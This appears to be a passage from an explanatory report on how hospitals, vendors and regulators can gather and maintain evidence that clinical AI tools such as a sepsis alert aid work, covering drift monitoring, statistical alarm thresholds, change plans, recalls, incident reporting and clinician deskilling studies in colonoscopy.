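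A trial able to show that missed sepsis had fallen from 1% to 0.5% would need thousands of sepsis patients in each group, and few vendors could afford one for every product. The academies' partial answer is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised, time-limited trial in which innovators test a tool on patients with safeguards while regulators learn how to apply the rules. Infobae's *Expertos europeos reclaman una "supervisión humana estricta" para la IA sanitaria* (2026) reports that the working group agreed that high-risk health AI needs strict human oversight. Luis Martí-Bonmatí, who co-chaired the group for FEAM, also thought overly rigid regulation would hold back tools with real clinical value.

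According to the Czech news site Volný, Eva Fialová, who was responsible for the report's chapter on legislation, says companies have no commercial reason to develop diagnostic AI for some conditions, even where it would help patients, and that public or other funding should pay for it. Strict evidence requirements would make such products even less profitable, which strengthens her case for public money. She thinks existing law can handle many of the situations that arise with AI in medicine, so an entirely new legal system isn't needed.

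The US National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) is less specific. It sets out six commitments for everyone involved, from developers to hospitals and patients: advance humanity, ensure equity, engage the people affected, improve the workforce's well-being, monitor performance, and innovate and learn. Monitoring performance is the closest to reliability engineering. The code is voluntary and doesn't specify how much evidence is needed, so a vendor and a hospital could both endorse it and still disagree about whether 100 supervised patients are enough evidence.

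The National Academies' main contribution for state and local government is the 2025 rapid expert consultation by Ghani, Langston and colleagues. HFES's *BOHSI Releases "Strategies for Integrating AI into State and Local Government Decision Making"* (2025) describes it as joint work by the Academies' Board on Human-Systems Integration and their Societal Experts Action Network. The consultation makes no policy recommendations and sets no standard of evidence. The officials who buy AI systems must therefore decide how much proof to demand, though a small county benefits office may have nobody who can assess a vendor's validation study.

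### Who has to prove what

These bodies differ most over who bears the burden of proof. Under the validity case, an institution that relies on an AI system's claim about a person must justify that claim. Mukundan and colleagues derive this duty from the Indian Supreme Court's 2017 judgment recognising privacy as a fundamental right. The European academies want governments to mandate proof of benefit, but their ten recommendations do not assign that work to either the manufacturer or the hospital. The National Academy of Medicine spreads responsibility across everyone who signs up to its code.

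Medical boards may hold individual doctors responsible for the AI they use. The Federation of State Medical Boards began drafting recommendations on clinical AI in October 2026, and KFF notes that the federation's leaders have previously argued for keeping physicians accountable for their use of AI. The same month, the American Medical Association released a framework for determining what evidence supports a system, what oversight it needs and who is accountable for its results. The framework covers AI agents that take on clinical functions, but it sets no requirements for doctors or developers.

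Accountability gives a doctor a reason to check the aid's advice, but she sees too few patients to prove that the aid works. If 50 clinicians share the hospital's 2,000 sepsis patients, each sees about 40 a year, and the aid misses about four of those. No clinician could tell from four misses whether the aid's sensitivity had fallen from 90% to 85%. The hospital could tell within a year, and a vendor with hundreds of customers could tell much sooner.

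A hospital can act before regulators settle this. Mukundan and colleagues mention purchasing conditions as one way to require evidence, and the sepsis hospital could use them. Its contract might require the vendor to supply test results for patients like the hospital's, state how many of those tested had sepsis, and report the version tested. The hospital would still have to measure c and d itself, because they depend on its staff.

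## Keeping the evidence valid after deployment

The hospital's figures for sensitivity, catch rate and timely treatment describe one version of the aid, used by one group of clinicians on one year's patients. Pan and colleagues warn about changes to the system, but a change in the patients or staff can also make this evidence out of date.

| What changes | Example | Likely first sign |
|---|---|---|
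| Patients | A new virus raises pulse and temperature in people without sepsis | More alerts, and later tests confirm fewer of them |
| Data | The laboratory buys a new blood analyser | The average of one test result jumps overnight |
| Practice | Doctors start giving antibiotics earlier | Errors rise although the inputs look the same |
| Model | The vendor installs a new version | Different scores on a fixed set of old cases |
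| Users | Experienced nurses leave, or staff come to trust the aid more | Clinicians catch fewer of the aid's mistakes |

Drift is a change in inputs, outcomes or practice after deployment that alters how well an aid performs. The changes in the first three rows are drift if they affect the aid's performance. A new model version is a deliberate change, so the hospital can at least ask the vendor to announce it.

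### The corrective loop

Engineers manage such changes with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. Staff record every failure in one place, find and fix its cause, and keep the record open until new data show that the fix worked.

The loop starts with a log. For each patient, the hospital needs to record the aid's version, the inputs it had at the time, its score, when a clinician saw the score, what the clinician did and the final diagnosis. Without the inputs, nobody can later tell whether the aid scored the patient badly or a blood result arrived late. The log also needs to include patients who had no alert, because the cases the aid missed are among them.

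The next step, detecting a change, takes longer than people expect. Once an alarm goes off, the hospital looks for the cause. It can rerun the aid on a fixed set of old cases, which Pan and colleagues call sentinel cases. If the scores match the originals, the model probably hasn't changed, and the hospital should check for changes in the patients, the data or the staff. Sorting the errors by laboratory, shift and ward may then show, for example, that most involve blood samples from a new analyser.

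Pan and colleagues treat retraining a model, revising a policy and tightening a limit as repairs, like replacing a worn part. They also want the response to grow with the risk. The hospital might begin by reviewing more charts, then require a second opinion on certain patients, and switch the aid off only if the danger is serious. Switching it off can also be unsafe, because clinicians working without it would miss cases too.

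Retesting is the step a busy hospital is most likely to skip. Suppose the error rate had risen from 5% to 8% and a repair was meant to bring it back to 5%. By the sample-size formula for trials, the hospital would need about 1,050 checked cases from before the repair and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement. At 200 checked cases a month, collecting each set would take more than five months.

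A shorter comparison can mislead. If a month were unusually bad only by chance, the next would probably be better whatever the hospital did, and a useless repair would seem to have worked.

### How long a change can go unnoticed

Suppose reviewers check 200 randomly chosen decisions a month, and 5% are normally wrong. They expect 10 errors a month, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1.

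A common rule sets the alarm at two standard deviations above the average, or 16.2, so it goes off at 17 errors. If nothing has changed, it will still go off in about 2.4% of months, or once every three and a half years.

If the true error rate then rises to 8%, reviewers can expect to find 16 errors in a month's sample of 200 decisions, one fewer than would trigger the alarm. They would miss the change in about 57% of months, and the chance of no alarm in three months is 18%. The hospital makes more than 8,000 decisions a month, so over those three months the aid and its users would make about 750 more wrong decisions than at the earlier rate.

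A lower threshold would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms. A better method is a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small excesses over time. Each month, reviewers subtract a reference value (here 13, midway between 10 and 16) from the number of errors and add the result to a running total, which they reset to zero whenever it turns negative. Starting from zero, three months with 16 errors each would bring the total to 3, 6 and then 9. With a limit of 8, the hospital would get an alarm in the third month, although no single month would have triggered the simpler rule.

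Neither method works well for untreated sepsis, the outcome that matters most. The hospital tolerates 10 untreated patients a year, or 2.5 a quarter. If that rate doubled, a two-standard-deviation alarm on the quarterly count would have only about a 38% chance of going off in any given quarter. The hospital should also track earlier and more frequent indicators, such as the time from alert to antibiotics, the share of alerts that later tests confirm, and how often clinicians override the aid.

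A random sample of 200 decisions also includes only about four patients with sepsis. To monitor missed cases, the hospital has to review all of its sepsis patients, roughly 167 a month, separately from the random sample.

### Counts, rates and apparent trends

An incident count means little unless we know how many decisions or hours of use produced it. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with California data on disengagements, which occur when a self-driving test car leaves autonomous mode. Waymo recorded 224 and Zoox 58, but Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times as high. Waymo's rate also seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as the simplest statistical model assumes. After allowing for this extra variation, called overdispersion, the researchers could not distinguish the decline from no change.

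Errors at the hospital would probably be overdispersed too, because failures tend to cluster. If the variance of the monthly count were twice what the formula assumes, false alarms would occur in roughly 7% of months instead of 2.4%. The hospital can avoid this by basing its threshold on the variation in past monthly counts.

Another weakness of disengagements as a measure of safety is that the count omits dangerous driving when nobody takes over. Similarly, a fall in overrides of the sepsis aid could mean that the aid has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking it, and only a chart review can distinguish the two.

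### Outcomes that the advice changes

The aid's advice is meant to change what happens to patients, which makes its accuracy harder to measure. Suppose early antibiotics stop 360 of the 1,800 correctly flagged patients from meeting the hospital's definition of sepsis. The records will then list those 360 alerts as false alarms. The share of correct alerts will appear to fall from 15.5% to 12.4%, and sensitivity from 90% to 87.8%, even though the aid is working as intended.

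Retraining the aid on these records would teach it that patients like those 360 do not develop sepsis, and it might then stop raising alerts for them.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Clinicians who come to rely on the aid may investigate fewer patients without an alert. If they never diagnose 50 of the 200 patients the aid misses, those 50 are left out of the sepsis count. The aid's sensitivity then appears to rise from 90% to 92.3% (1,800 out of 1,950), even though care has got worse.

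The cleanest remedy is to withhold the aid's output from a random share of patients and see what happens to them. But if the hospital did this for 5% of patients, about 90 people with sepsis each year would lose an alert that might have helped them. That is hard to justify once the hospital has good evidence that the aid works. Experts can instead review a random sample of charts, including those of patients who had no alert, without seeing the aid's score. They can count a patient as a true case if the evidence for sepsis was strong when treatment began, whatever happened afterwards. They will still miss patients whose charts lack the tests that would have revealed the disease.

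### Approved change plans

If a regulator had to review every update, vendors might leave known faults in place to avoid the paperwork. An approved change plan lets a vendor make certain updates without a new application if it follows a procedure the regulator accepted in advance. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. A plan describes the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks, and the device must keep its intended use. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for changes that the provider specified in advance and included in the initial assessment.

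For the sepsis aid, a plan might let the vendor retrain the model every quarter if sensitivity and specificity both stayed at or above 90% on stored cases that the developers had never seen. The plan would not let the vendor extend the aid to children.

Each update should always be compared with the version the regulator approved. If the plan allowed each update to be up to one percentage point less sensitive than the version before it, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 85% without violating the plan.

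Even a strict plan such as this covers only the aid. Suppose a new version still catches 90% of sepsis cases but misses different patients, whose symptoms are less obvious to the nurse who reviews patients without alerts. If the other checks catch 85% of these missed cases, down from 95%, the number of untreated patients rises from 10 to 30 a year, although the vendor has followed its plan exactly. The plan could also require the vendor to report which patients the new version misses, so that the hospital can test its staff on those cases before accepting the update.

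### Recalls, incident reports and near misses

Recalls give a partial picture of how AI medical devices fail in use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or about 6%, had been recalled, 182 times in total. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed faults that soon appeared in ordinary use. But the 6% figure is not a failure rate, because nobody knows how many patients each device assessed, and a device that nobody monitors closely is unlikely to be recalled.

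Adverse event reports have the same gap. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examines the FDA's database of these reports and concludes that the existing system is insufficient for assessing whether AI devices are safe and effective. A report also depends on someone suspecting the device, which is unlikely when the sepsis aid gave no alert for a sick patient.

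A survey by ECRI (2026), a US patient safety nonprofit, shows how uncertain hospitals are about AI errors. Most of its 124 respondents were responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

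We cannot infer from these percentages how often AI tools fail. The sample is small, ECRI did not say in its announcement how it recruited the respondents, and people who have seen a problem may be more likely to respond. Perhaps the most worrying result is that 35% were unsure, since finding out about such errors is part of their job.

In August 2026, ECRI published the survey and expanded its reporting network, which now explicitly accepts reports of suspected AI errors and near misses. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and alert manufacturers and regulators to serious hazards. According to ECRI, no central body tracks how often AI tools in healthcare produce wrong outputs or how often these reach patients. Its network can't supply those rates either, because it receives reports of problems without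 a count of uses. But it can find a fault that occurs once a year at each of 50 hospitals.

In 2025, the National Academies committee on machine learning in safety-critical systems called for an independent body to analyse the causes of incidents, including near misses, and for enforced upgrades to remove known causes from systems already in use. Independence matters because a vendor and the hospital using its system each have a reason to blame the other. ECRI already does something like this independent analysis for healthcare, but it cannot force vendors to upgrade their systems.

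Near misses are valuable partly because they are more common than harm. If other checks catch 190 of the aid's 200 missed cases, the hospital has 19 near misses to learn from for every patient who goes untreated. Most hospitals would record these 190 as ordinary diagnoses. If the chart included a single question about whether the aid had missed the case, the hospital could use them to study what the aid gets wrong.

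### Loss of skill as a failure of the backup

Clinicians back up the aid by catching its mistakes while it is running and doing its work when it isn't. Engineers regularly start emergency generators because a standby machine can fail without anyone noticing. Clinicians' ability to find sepsis could also decline unnoticed if they no longer practise doing it without the aid.

The best-known evidence is the before-and-after colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to find polyps in late 2021. The centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with and without it. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without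 AI in roughly the three months afterwards.

The detection rate for adenomas (precancerous growths) fell by 6 percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high as before. Each of the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

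Critics have offered several other explanations. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload may have tired or rushed the doctors. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

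Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that the study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. It was also unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to colonoscopy without AI. The researchers acknowledged that the largest falls came at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as would be expected if those rates had been partly luck.

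The results from the days with AI add to the doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those colonoscopies, more than on the days without AI but less than before the AI arrived. Either the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas and the AI only partly made up for it, or something else, such as workload or the mix of patients, had lowered detection on all days. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first explanation. If they are right, some randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison group were performing below their usual standard.

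A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
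| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. A loss as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely, but a fall of about five percentage points is still possible. The trial also lasted more than three years, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill, especially among the less experienced doctors.

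The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If regular users get into the habit of waiting for the AI's markers, this could hurt their performance on days without it, but the habit could fade once they stop using AI altogether. An eye-tracking experiment that both teams cite found that doctors' eyes moved less when AI was marking polyps, which fits this explanation. Sánchez classes the Polish result as a signal from a single study open to confounding, which seems right.

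van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter published under the study's own title, argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as institutions preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their own study as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

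The hospital can't wait for those trials, because it depends on its backup every day. If its other checks caught 95% of the cases the aid missed, and that share fell by a fifth to 76%, about the same proportional drop as in Poland, 48 sepsis patients a year would go untreated instead of 10. No evidence shows that sepsis clinicians would lose this much skill, but a far smaller loss would put the hospital over its limit.

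Testing clinicians as a backup for the aid takes more cases than any one of them sees. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unaided misses from 15% to 20%, the hospital would need about 900 judgments of sepsis cases in each of two rounds, one before it switches the aid on and one after. With 50 clinicians, each would judge 18 old sepsis cases per round, mixed with enough other patients that nobody can guess the answer. The hospital should not delay the first round, because once the aid is on, it can no longer measure how well its clinicians did before they had it.
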